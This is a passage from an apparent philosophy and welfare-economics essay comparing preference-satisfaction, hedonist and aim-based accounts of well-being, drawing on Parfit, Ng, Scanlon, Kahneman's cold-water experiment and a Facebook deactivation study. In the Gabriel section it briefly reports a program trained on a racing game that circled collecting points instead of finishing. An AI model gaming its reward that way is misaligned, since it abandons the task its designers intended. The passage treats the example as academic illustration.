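The exile might say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, which sounds like a preference about his own life. Parfit replies that when he cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where someone would later cut that cheek, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. This answers the exile's rewording, but it is less convincing about the exile himself, since his children are a much larger part of his life than Parfit's cheek was of Confucius's.

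Lukas instead accepts that the recovery is good for the traveller. On his theory, the value of a life is the total intensity of the desires that come true minus the total intensity of those that fail. The traveller benefits from the combination of wanting the recovery and its happening, not from the recovery alone. Lukas also accepts that it is good for him if people flourish in the 29th century, or if the number of atoms in the universe is prime, provided that he wants these things.

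This may be acceptable when judging a single life, but it has worse results when a group adds up the good in many lives. Suppose a thousand people read about the stranger and want her to recover. On Lukas's theory, her recovery would be good for 1,001 people. If there were only enough medicine for one patient, she would come ahead of someone just as ill whom no newspaper had mentioned. The readers' sympathy is admirable, but it is hard to believe that curing her benefits all of them.

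### Wants that change

People's preferences can depend on what they have already chosen. Parfit imagines choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, knowing he would never regret either choice. If his later preference determined which evening was better, each would be better than the other. He therefore compares how strong his preference would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading the play is better for him.

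Adding up preferences over a lifetime causes further trouble. Suppose someone gives a woman a drug that she will crave every morning for the rest of her life. She will always have a supply, and neither the craving nor the injection feels good or bad. She would rather not be an addict, but this wish is weak and each morning's craving is extremely strong. If every satisfied desire counts according to its strength, the addiction makes her life much better, which is absurd. A theorist can't solve this by ignoring all the desires that people would rather not have. Someone in severe pain would rather not have her desire for it to stop, so the rule would ignore that desire, and her pain could not be bad for her.

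Parfit favours counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. The woman's global preference is not to be an addict, and she already took the morning cravings into account when she formed it. Global preferences also fit his judgement that fifty excellent years would be better for him than an endless life barely worth living, even though the endless life would eventually contain more satisfied desires.

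Harsanyi avoids adding up preferences over time by counting only those a person has now, including those about her future. This gives one answer at any moment, but the answer may change. A student who wants to give everything to her career may wish at fifty that she had had children. Her global preference would then have changed too, so Parfit's proposal doesn't remove the difficulty. Hare acknowledged that it is hard to balance present desires against future ones and did not try to settle the question in his chapter. Hedonists have less difficulty here because they count each feeling when it occurs.

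### Self-sacrifice and preferences as evidence

A fully informed and rational woman may choose to suffer a harm so that someone else escapes it. If her welfare consists in getting what she prefers with full information, her choice has made her better off. On this view, nobody who was well informed and thinking clearly could ever sacrifice her own good, because whatever she chose would count as best for her.

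One reply is that "prefer" has two senses. In an example Fanciullo takes from Hausman, Jill drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. She would prefer wine in one sense, but in another she prefers water, because her ranking takes the promise into account. Fanciullo calls a preference genuine if it reflects what attracts or repels the person, and behavioural if it reflects everything that moves her to act. Someone who loathes the dentist but goes anyway has only a behavioural preference for going. Fanciullo ties welfare to genuine preferences and choice to behavioural ones, so people can sacrifice their own good by choosing what does not attract them.

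Fanciullo's distinction works for sacrifices made out of duty. It works less well for a mother who gladly gives her son the last of the food, because she is genuinely attracted to his having it. Parfit's traveller also genuinely wanted the stranger to recover. To handle these cases, a theorist would need to add something like Parfit's rule that only preferences about one's own life count.

Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, thinks that no such repair will work. He rejects the everyday sense of "prefer", in which a person can prefer one thing and do another out of duty. If welfare were the satisfaction of preferences in that sense, people would always be worse off for keeping a commitment they would prefer to break, yet doing the right thing is sometimes good for the person who does it. So he uses the economists' sense, in which a preference is a ranking that takes everything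 into account. But those rankings include duties and concern for others, so satisfying a person's preferences is not the same as benefiting that person, even if the preferences are informed and rational. A theorist could define preference as a ranking by expected benefit to oneself, but then people would prefer what they believed was best for them only by definition.

Hausman's alternative, developed with McPherson, is to treat people's preferences as evidence of their welfare when they are self-interested and well informed. The preferences in the objections are then poor evidence. Ron's request gives his doctor little evidence of what is good for Ron, because Ron is wrong about the medicines. The traveller's wish is not evidence of his own welfare, because he has it for the stranger's sake. A group that takes this view will ask why people want something before it counts their preference.

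The view leaves open what the preferences are evidence of, as Hersch objected. Sarch adds that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence there is. Hausman does not take them to be evidence of happiness. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), he argues that economists should keep preference satisfaction as their measure because the notion of happiness is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. That may be good advice about measurement, but when members' informed preferences conflict with their happiness, a group also needs to know which of the two is closer to their good.

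### Ng's argument from informed preferences to happiness

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Harsanyi should have gone further. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) argues that anyone who corrects people's preferences for Harsanyi's reasons will end up counting happiness.

Ng uses "welfare" to mean happiness. He gives three reasons why people's preferences may depart from their own welfare: they may be ignorant or lack foresight, they may care about the welfare of others, or they may be irrational. He counts as irrational any departure that the first two reasons do not explain. Harsanyi's informed preferences already correct for ignorance, and his exclusion of spurious preferences removes much of what Ng calls irrationality, so Ng concentrates on concern for others.

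Ng imagines a society of two people and writes w for a person's welfare and u for her utility, meaning how strongly she prefers an outcome. Person 1 cares only about his own welfare, so u₁ = w₁. Person 2 also cares about person 1's welfare, half as much as her own, so u₂ = w₂ + 0.5w₁. Ng assumes that the two people's numbers can be compared.

| Outcome | w₁ | w₂ | Summed welfare | u₁ | u₂ | Summed utility |
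|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If z is not available, summed welfare selects x and summed utility selects y. Summed utility is w₁ + w₂ + 0.5w₁, or 1.5w₁ + w₂, so it counts person 1's welfare one and a half times and person 2's once. Ng thinks x is clearly better. In x one person has a welfare of 7 and the other 2, and in y one has 6 and the other 2, so anyone who treats the two people alike and thinks more welfare is better must choose x.

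Person 2 prefers x to y, with a utility of 8 in x and 5 in y. Moving from x to y lowers her welfare by 5 points, but her utility falls by only 3 because she is pleased for person 1, who gains 4. A group that adds utilities therefore chooses y, since his gain of 4 is larger than her loss of 3. If she were not generous, her loss would be 5 and the group would choose x. If ten people cared about person 1 as much as she does, his welfare would count six times.

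Person 2's concern for person 1 is no reason to give person 1 extra weight, because summing welfare already gives him full weight. Ng uses the example of parents and children. Laws against neglect should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as a parent's, but not more.

Ng would still count some of what people feel about each other. He distinguishes "minding", when another person's fate makes someone happier or sadder, from "concerning", when she cares about it apart from any effect on her own happiness. Suppose a lottery will decide which of two people dies. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more grief. That grief is part of the relatives' own welfare, so counting it isn't double counting. Harsanyi had elsewhere proposed ignoring all preferences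 about what other people should have ("external preferences"), even kind ones. Ng thinks this goes too far if it means ignoring a mother's grief for her child.

Some economists told Ng that pure concern for others does not exist, since helping another person must make the helper happier. He answers with a case where the Devil gives someone two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A gives her 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. Button B gives her 999 trillion and everyone else 100 trillion. Whichever she presses, she will forget the present world and never hear of the others again, so she cannot feel guilt or satisfaction afterwards. Ng says most people would press B, though they would be happier with A.

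### Must a defender of informed preferences follow him?

Ng seems right about double counting. A group that adds up preferences should not count person 2's loss as smaller because she is kind. But the group can fix this by leaving out her concern for person 1, without having to count happiness. If w stands for how well each person's own life goes by her own informed preferences, the arithmetic is the same and x still wins. A scientist who wants to know the truth about her field, even if it makes her less happy, has a wish that isn't concern for anyone else, so counting it doesn't count anyone's welfare twice.

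Ng would call the scientist irrational, but only because he defines as irrational any preference against one's own happiness that ignorance and concern for others do not explain. So he needs a further reason to discount her wish. He asks why Harsanyi ignores the hand-washer's compulsion if satisfying preferences matters in itself. Harsanyi can answer that the hand-washer, on reflection, does not want to live like that, but the scientist may reflect just as carefully and still want the truth.

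Many of Ng's other examples fit this answer. He once interviewed a young man who would save nothing even at an interest rate of several hundred per cent, and who agreed to save only when Ng offered to turn each dollar into a million within a year. Ng also cites a newspaper report of a man in Tianjin who earned about 600 yuan a month and half starved himself for over four months to buy a phone for more than 9,000 yuan. He fainted while cycling from friend to friend to show it off. Both men might well reject their choices on reflection, in which case their informed preferences would match Ng's judgment. If they stood by their choices, it would be less obvious that they were wrong about their own good.

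In Ng's hardest case, a woman finds a box in her office that contains a photograph of a soldier raping her mother. A colleague tells her what is in it, but she still cannot overcome her curiosity. Seeing the photograph would disturb her badly and do nobody any good. Ng thinks the colleague should take the box away, and says he would be grateful in her place. But if she would be grateful too, she has a considered preference for not looking. If she calmly insisted that she wanted to know, and never changed her mind, fewer people would agree with Ng.

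He also argues that many of people's preferences evolved because they helped spread genes, not because they made anyone happy. But pleasure and pain evolved for the same reason, so this argument supports counting happiness no more than the hedonist's earlier evolutionary argument did. Finally, he imagines future computers that have preferences but no feelings, and thinks it clear that their preferences would not count morally. If he is right, a being's preferences matter only if it can feel, but this doesn't show that only feelings matter for beings that can.

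So a defender of informed preferences can avoid the view that only happiness counts, but she has to give up the idea that everything people want counts as their good. She has to leave out what they want purely for other people's sake, as Parfit's Success Theory does. She also has to accept that counting blades of grass is good for the grass-counter if he still wants to do it when he is informed.

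The hundred people who all prefer Y, although all of them would be happier under Z, are an awkward case for Ng. Concern for one another's happiness can't explain their preference, since it would lead them to prefer Z. Unless they wish each other ill or care about people outside the group, Ng has to conclude that every one of them is misinformed or irrational. He accepts that following people's preferences may be best in practice in most cases, because happiness is hard to use as a guide and overriding people's wishes has bad side effects.

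## Can a group go by what people intend?

A group that counts intentions could try to achieve the aim behind people's votes, such as quieter streets, instead of doing what they voted for. But people who say that intentions matter often mean that a person's intention makes an act right or wrong, and that does not help a group rank outcomes.

Suppose two councillors vote for a new clinic. One wants to treat the sick, and the other wants his brother to get the building contract. Anyone who judges acts by the intentions behind them will think better of the councillor who cares about the sick, but the clinic treats the same patients either way. When the council is still choosing between a clinic and a library, knowing that the supporters of both mean well doesn't help. If the patients mind why the clinic was built, a hedonist can count their hurt feelings and a preference theorist can count their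 wish for honest councillors, without treating the intention as good or bad in itself.

### From the words to the aim

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences, her interests, and values. A human official acting for someone has the same options. Suppose a woman asks a town planner to get the lorries off Mill Street.

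If the planner follows her instructions to the letter, he bans every lorry, so nobody collects her rubbish. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. He also describes a program trained to maximise its score in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

If the planner follows the woman's intention, he sees that she meant through traffic and lets the dustcarts in. To do this he has to know many things she didn't say, such as what people usually mean when they complain about lorries. Gabriel thinks this is better than literal obedience, but warns that intentions can be misinformed or harmful. For example, the woman may intend the lorries to go past the primary school instead.

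The planner could look at what she does. She has lived on Mill Street for twenty years and once turned down a flat on a quieter street at the same rent. Perhaps the noise doesn't bother her, or perhaps she stayed because her mother lives next door. Gabriel points out that many sets of goals fit any given behaviour. Her past choices are also little guide to how she would choose between Mill Street with lorries and without them, because nobody has offered her that choice. And she may have put up with the noise only because she never expected anything better.

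To follow her informed preference, the planner might measure the noise and find that what wakes her at night is a factory fan. If she knew this, she would ask for a quieter fan. But if she wants the lorries sent past the house of a neighbour she hates, more information may not change her mind.

Suppose the exhaust fumes are damaging her lungs, but she cares only about the noise and would settle for double glazing even if she knew about the fumes. A planner who goes by her interests moves the lorries to another road anyway. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about the core elements of well-being, such as health and education, than about which aims are rational. The planner still needs a way to weigh her lungs against those of the people on the other road.

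The planner needs values to do that, and by values Gabriel means beliefs about what ought to be done. The planner might split the traffic between two roads, or keep it away from the school. Gabriel prefers going by values because moral principles can allow for what people ask for while protecting others, and can take account of fairness and rights.

Values help the planner decide what he should do, and the fair decision may be worse for the woman than another he could have made. Her intentions are a guide to what she wants, and correcting her words to fit them is easy to defend, since she would probably agree as soon as he mentioned the dustcarts. But the correction is good for her only if getting what she is aiming at is good for her.

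### Is success good for a person?

Some philosophers think that success is good for people as long as their aims are worth having. Raz (2004), in *The role of well-being*, says that well-being consists in "a wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals". Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, makes the weaker claim that success in one's rational aims is one of the things that make a life go better. He concentrates on aims that a person actually has and has no good reason to give up. These need not be projects that can be completed. A man can aim to be a good son without ever having decided to.

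Having an aim takes more than wanting something. Suppose two neighbours equally want a derelict park restored. One spends ten years raising money for it while the other just hopes. When the park reopens, a theorist who counts all preferences must say that both gained equally. On Scanlon's view, only the campaigner has succeeded in an aim. In Scanlon's example, someone wants a distant star to contain certain elements. His life is no better if it does, unless he is an astronomer who has devoted his life to a theory that this would confirm. Similarly, the thousand newspaper readers who want a sick stranger to recover gain nothing from her recovery, because they never made it their aim.

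Scanlon also argues that informed desires do not help explain what is good for people. Suppose a man would badly want to learn French if he fully appreciated how it would change his life. French is worth learning because of the enjoyment and other benefits he would get from it, not because he would want to learn it. A person's aims do help explain what is good for them, because nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, so it matters which things they have chosen to pursue.

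This approach also helps with wants that change. If a man devotes years to a political movement and then gives up hope, its later success can still make his life better, as long as the cause was worthwhile. If he has since joined an opposing movement and both causes are worthwhile, Scanlon would compare how much time and effort he gave each movement and how much he contributed to its success. People also cannot improve their lives by collecting aims that are easy to fulfil, because ease is not a good reason to have an aim.

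Keller (2004), in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals*, argues that achieving any goal makes a person better off in one respect, even if the goal is worthless, crazy or immoral. The blog post *Flourishing* (2004) quotes his conditions: the person must intend to put some effort into the goal, and must reach it partly through her own efforts. The more productive effort she puts in, the more the achievement adds to her welfare. On this view, the man who counts blades of grass gains something by finishing a lawn, though Keller can add that his life is going badly in other ways. Scanlon can deny that the man gains anything from the success itself.

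*Flourishing* suggests that a preference theorist could reach the same results by assuming that people also want to achieve things through their own efforts. This works for people who do want that. But suppose the campaigner cares only about the park and would have been just as pleased if the city had restored it without her. Keller has to say that she is better off because she did the work herself, which is hard to believe.

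According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, hedonists deny that the failure of a life's project in itself lowers a person's welfare, so they reject all these theories. An aim theorist can say that Judy was worse off when her institution collapsed, even though she never heard about the collapse. But success cannot be the whole of welfare, because a baby has few aims, and an unexpected sunny afternoon is good for someone who was not pursuing it. Scanlon can accept this because he counts success as only one part of welfare.

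Aims are also awkward for a group to add up. If effort makes success more valuable, building a road becomes a better outcome the longer its supporters have campaigned for it, and a council that took this into account would reward people for campaigning. If only worthwhile aims count, somebody has to judge which aims are worthwhile. The group can avoid that judgement by following Keller, but then it has to count the sadist's success as a benefit to him.

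### Voting on the common good

People can also share an aim. Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), held that when people in an assembly regard themselves as a single body, they have a single will directed at "their common preservation and general well-being". He called this the general will, and distinguished it from the sum of what each person privately wants. He thought an assembly voting on a law should ask whether the law agrees with the general will, rather than whether each citizen likes it. On this view, a citizen who loses the vote was mistaken about the general will, and Rousseau thought this explained how the citizen could be free while obeying a law he had opposed.

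In the group of a hundred, X wins when people vote for what they want. If they vote for what is best for everyone, the sixty may well switch to Y, because it is only slightly worse for them and much better for the forty. But voters who think the common good is happiness will choose Z. To vote this way, each voter must already have a view about what is good for the group. Rousseau's proposal therefore changes what people vote on but does not settle whether they should count happiness or preferences.

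Losing a vote is evidence of a mistake only if majorities tend to judge correctly. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 when they do. Suppose one of two laws is better, and each voter judges independently and has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that a majority of three voters is right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent. With 101 voters it rises to about 98 per cent. But if each voter has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of the 101 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Voters who all trust the same newspaper are not independent, so adding more of them improves the majority's accuracy much less.

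The result is also hard to interpret if people answer different questions. Suppose considerate citizens vote for the common good while everyone else votes selfishly. The selfish voters' interests then count twice, once in their own votes and again in the considerate voters' votes, which is the double counting Ng objected to.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed going by a shared will that people do not have yet. He was asking what goal to give a future AI system powerful enough to reshape the world, and he didn't want its programmers to impose their own morality. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B.

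Anyone serving Fred's intention would also give him box B. Yudkowsky goes much further, and would have the AI system do the following:

1. Work out what each person would want if they knew more and thought faster.
2. Allow for the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred and would later be horrified, the killing is not part of his volition.
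3. Model how people would change as they grew up further together, since they influence one another.
4. Act where the resulting wishes agree, and leave options open where they depend on decisions people have not yet made. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent.
5. Leave out any desire that people would not want it to count, and replace the whole method if they would prefer another.

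The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop rather than guess. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) defends the proposal as an alternative to programming in one moral theory, which would raise many philosophical and ethical difficulties.

In the group of a hundred, this method would treat the choice between Y and Z much as a count of informed preferences does, but Yudkowsky adds a way to handle disagreement. Under it, the forty might be able to block X, though perhaps not bring about Y, because they strongly prefer Y to X while the sixty only slightly prefer X to Y.

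However, people's extrapolated wishes would include their moral convictions and their hopes for others, so agreement among those wishes would show what people wanted done, not necessarily what was good for them. Yudkowsky did not claim that the result would have moral authority. He also wrote that he would refuse to help people get some things, even if their extrapolated wishes agreed on them.

Two days after writing the essay, he added that it was "already obsolete" because he had confused choosing a starting procedure with describing a good arrangement for people to live under. He now thought that his rules about how much agreement the system needed belonged mainly to the arrangement. A starting procedure that required compromise might make it too hard for people to adopt a better one. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the whole idea obsolete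 almost immediately, but his own note revises those rules and keeps the basic proposal, though he said he might scrap that too in 2005.

The answer may depend on how the system improves people. Suppose a woman is torn between her faith and her career as a scientist, and wishes she were more devout. She may lose that wish if she first learns a great deal more science, but if she first becomes more devout, she may learn the same science and keep her faith. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers' choices would make a huge difference, and that there might be several end points, each best by its own standard. If one order of steps gave no coherent answer, he would let the programmers try another, but not try many versions in search of a result they liked. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* raises a related problem for theories of individual well-being: once a theorist starts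 specifying which desires are mistaken, it is hard to know where to stop.

People's wishes may also fail to converge. Yudkowsky hoped that many disagreements came from factual errors and poor reasoning. He also hoped that hatreds would cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, and that goodwill would add up, since people who love everyone want much the same thing. This seems too hopeful, because hatreds cancel only when they are about equally strong on both sides, and a large majority may hate a small minority. Yudkowsky admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, and he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and refuse it. Even without hatred, two people who know the same facts may disagree about whether an unhappy truth is better than a happy illusion.

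Someone also has to choose whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky would start with all living humans and let them decide later whether to add chimpanzees, who would have no say in that decision. Infants also pose a problem, because he thought nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult. A system that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might therefore turn the infant into something quite different. He expected most other people to want infants to grow up normally, and he would let those people's wishes settle the matter. He acknowledged that the programmers would still be the ones who decide to hand such decisions to humanity.

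Yudkowsky did not want people to do this to each other. He thought they extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering, so a helpful friend should go no further than the other person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By this rule, the planner may let the dustcarts into Mill Street and tell the woman about the factory fan. But if she still wants the lorries gone, he can't leave them there and claim to be following her wishes.

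## How far apart are what people choose and what they feel?

The amnesiac with two toasters chose badly because he could not remember the shocks. To find out whether people with ordinary memories also choose what feels worse, researchers need a measure of feeling that does not depend on choice. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues propose measuring how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is at each moment, which they call instant utility, and adding it up over time.

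### Adding up moments

People can report instant utility by turning a knob while they watch a film, or by giving a number every minute during a medical procedure. The scale needs a stable zero. Kahneman and his colleagues think people can recognise "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" much as they recognise a neutral temperature. Someone who keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one will eventually have the same neutral feeling in both hands, neither hot nor cold.

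When people rate one pain at −5 and another at −3, the ratings alone do not show how much worse the first pain is. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, explains that an observer can decide this by comparing durations. An observer who thinks one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3 can rescale the ratings so that −5 counts for twice as much as −3.

Kahneman and his colleagues prove that an episode's total utility is a sum of this kind if three conditions hold. Adding a neutral stretch of time must not change the episode's value. Feeling better at some moment must never make the whole episode worse. And replacing one stretch of experience with a better one must improve the whole episode, whatever comes before or after. The last condition lets an observer value each stretch separately. The order of the experiences then makes no difference, because the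 total depends only on how long the person spends at each level of feeling.

Both assumptions would be absurd if they were about events. A strenuous walk is more attractive after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and his colleagues accept this, but they add up people's feelings rather than events. If tennis has made the walk exhausting, the walker will report feeling worse during it, so the total already reflects the effect of the tennis.

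Mitrouchev still objects, using the example of John, who plays football, which he rates at 6, and then has a beer, which he rates at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he enjoys it a little less, at 5, and running on a full stomach feels like −3, so the total is only 2. Mitrouchev concludes that order matters. But it matters here only because John feels different things in the two cases, and the theory already ranks the first afternoon 11 points higher. The theory would treat order as irrelevant only if John felt a 6 and a 7 either way.

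Nozick's rising and falling lives are a harder case because they contain the same feelings in a different order. Mitrouchev reports an answer from Kahneman's later work. A man wins $500 and $10,000 in quick succession and then dies. He would enjoy the prizes more if the smaller one came first. But if we know only that the man had one great pleasure and one small one just before his death, Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first. That seems right about two pleasures in an afternoon, but it is less persuasive about whole lives.

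The sum also gives every moment equal weight, whenever it occurs. Mitrouchev suggests that a man might reasonably give more weight to the evening, when he plays with his cat, than to the morning, when he drags himself to work. If he enjoys playing with the cat more, his ratings already reflect that. If he gives evenings more weight even when he feels the same, he resembles Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays, and Mitrouchev acknowledges that Parfit would ask the man with the cat for a reason.

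Total happiness depends on how long feelings last as well as how intense they are, so a brief high may not be worth the long misery that follows it. Kahneman and his colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction are ignoring how long the misery lasts.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students at the University of California to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, students put their other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the researchers gradually warmed the water to 15°C. Most students found the warmer water less painful, but still painful. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. They all expected a third trial, and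 the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69 per cent, chose the long one.

Nobody trying to minimise pain would choose the long trial, because it contains all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking people to report their pain as they felt it, 24 of 37 still chose the long trial.

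Their explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last moment, and mostly ignore how long it went on. Suppose pain stays at 8 for 60 seconds in both trials, then falls evenly from 8 to 4 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Adding up the pain second by second gives 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. Averaging the worst and last moments gives 8 for the short trial and 6 for the long one. The students' choices fit this pattern. Of the 21 whose pain fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

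Most of the students wrongly said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. On average they knew it had lasted longer, but knowing this had little to do with which trial they chose. "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense," one muttered after comparing the durations.

People neglect duration outside the laboratory too. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations), which lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely. How long the procedure took had almost no correlation (0.03) with how bad patients later thought it had been, while the average of the worst and last moments had a correlation of 0.67. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers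 asked whether a better memory would make patients more willing to return for later examinations. If it did, even a hedonist might favour the extra minute, because catching an illness early could spare patients much more pain.

The researchers called the students' choice of the long trial in the cold-water experiment a mistake. They found no sign that anyone wanted to endure more pain or was willing to suffer for a nicer memory. When other people compared descriptions of a long and a short trial, they almost always chose less pain. The students would probably have switched too if they had seen the comparison clearly. Their informed preference was for the short trial, so someone who counts informed preferences can agree with the hedonist here.

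Experience does not always correct the mistake. In a similar experiment with unpleasant noises, the pattern persisted over ten choices in a row. But all these episodes were short, and the people in them could only endure or watch. Someone choosing a career has more time to think and more factors to consider. Mitrouchev argues that there is no significant evidence that what people choose differs from what feels best to them. This is hard to reconcile with the cold-water results, but he is right that we can learn little from them about larger choices.

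### What Kahneman came to doubt

Kahneman eventually left happiness research, and he gave one of his reasons in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018). The economist Tyler Cowen asked him why people don't spend more time with their friends if they enjoy it so much. Kahneman answered that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives rather than to maximise how they feel, and that this leads them in "completely different directions". He thought this was because each moment is gone at once and only memories stay. Cowen asked whether he had maximised how he felt or his satisfaction in his own life, and he said neither.

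He told the newspaper *Haaretz* much the same that year. Mitrouchev quotes him as saying that he had developed tools for advancing "an asset that I think is important but most people aren't interested in".

This doubt is about what people want, so a hedonist about welfare can accept it. It matters more to anyone who hoped a measure of experience would also capture what people care about.

Mitrouchev suggests that remembered utility, meaning how good or bad people later judge an experience to have been, may matter more than how it felt at the time. But the students' memories of the cold water misled them, and on this measure a doctor could improve an examination by adding a minute of discomfort. Life satisfaction is a better candidate. It depends on a person's standards and aims as well as her memories, so a group that counts it has moved some way from feelings towards preferences.

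### Choosing against one's own forecast

If people want things other than happiness, they should sometimes choose an option they expect to make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this with hypothetical choices. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left less time for sleep. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them more subjective well-being, such as happiness or satisfaction with life.

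Respondents usually said they would choose the option they expected to give them greater well-being, but there were systematic exceptions. Their expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers accounted for expected well-being.

Mistaken forecasts of happiness cannot explain the gap between the two rankings, because each respondent gave both herself. Someone who picks the $140,000 job while expecting it to make her less happy must have another reason for picking it. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* questions whether such choices are mistakes. Some may be, since people can choose out of habit or vanity, but it is reasonable to want a sense of purpose and control over one's life for oneself. If people choose for the sake of their family's happiness,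 however, a group that counts both that preference and the family members' own welfare would count the family's happiness twice, as Ng pointed out.

The survey compares people's choices with their forecasts, and in both, people could be wrong about how either job would feel. The jobs were also imaginary, so people had nothing at stake when they answered. Akay, Bargain and Jara (2019) studied real choices between income and free time in *"Fair" Welfare Comparisons with Heterogeneous Tastes*, using a survey of British households from 1996 to 2005. They looked only at single people, because it is hard to tell what each member of a couple wants.

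Akay and his colleagues used two methods to estimate how people trade income against leisure. The first used the hours people worked, given their wages and taxes. The second used how satisfied people said they were with their income and with their leisure, weighted by how strongly each predicted satisfaction with life as a whole. They then used each set of estimates to rank people from worst off to best off. The two rankings were strongly correlated, and for 77 per cent of people the difference in rank was not statistically significant.

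This is reassuring for an official who has only one kind of data, but it does not mean that 77 per cent of people had chosen what felt best. Noisy data can miss small but real differences, and if everybody undervalued leisure to the same extent, the order from worst off to best off might hardly change. Satisfaction with income is also a judgement, not a moment-by-moment feeling. Akay and his colleagues note that other researchers have found larger gaps in studies of where people live or what they buy.

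They suggest that the remaining differences may come from poor health, a shortage of suitable jobs, irrational behaviour, or goals other than well-being. A shortage of jobs limits what people can choose, rather than being an error or a goal, so a woman who works forty hours a week because nobody will offer her twenty has not shown that she prefers forty.

### Leaving Facebook for four weeks

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, measured both what people chose and how it affected them. In autumn 2018 they recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked for the lowest payment each would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. They designed the procedure so that users did best by giving their true price. After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook users generally, they found a median price of $100 and a mean of $180. Among the 61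 per cent who had asked for less than $102, they paid a random selection to deactivate and compared them with the others in that group.

Leaving freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time following the news. Their well-being, which the researchers measured by asking about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety among other things, rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with those who stayed. This is a small gain, about 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy. The researchers also texted people each day to ask how they felt, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring instant utility. Those answers improved too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

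An official who goes by prices would value four weeks of Facebook at $31 billion, which is the mean price people asked for going without it multiplied by an estimated 172 million American users. An official who goes by reported well-being would conclude that people were slightly better off without it, at least those who had asked for less than $102.

The later prices help to explain the conflict. The researchers asked everyone at the start how much money they would want to stay off Facebook for a second four weeks, and asked again after the first four weeks. The price fell by up to 14 per cent among those who had left, relative to the change among those who had stayed. About 80 per cent of those who had left agreed that leaving had been good for them. Several weeks later, those who had left reported using the Facebook app 22 per cent less than those who had stayed.

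The 14 per cent roughly indicates how much of the price came from a mistake that a month away could correct. On this reading, someone who first asked for $100 had overvalued Facebook by up to $14, and would still want at least $86 to stay away. But a month may be too short to break a habit, and a person might not notice a gain of 0.09 standard deviations. Those who had left Facebook were also more likely to click on an email about tools for limiting their social media use. Someone who wants help to use Facebook less probably does not have a considered goal every time she opens it.

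Other users may have had good reasons for wanting Facebook back. Those who left knew less about recent news than those who stayed, and were more likely to agree that Facebook helps people follow the news. Someone who would rather be well informed than slightly more cheerful is not making a mistake. Allcott and his colleagues do not say whether the surveys or the prices measure welfare better. They note that happiness surveys may leave out things people care about, and that researchers can easily manipulate the prices people name. Better data could reduce both problems, but would not show whether being informed is good for a person who gets no happiness from it.

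### Leaving TikTok alone or together

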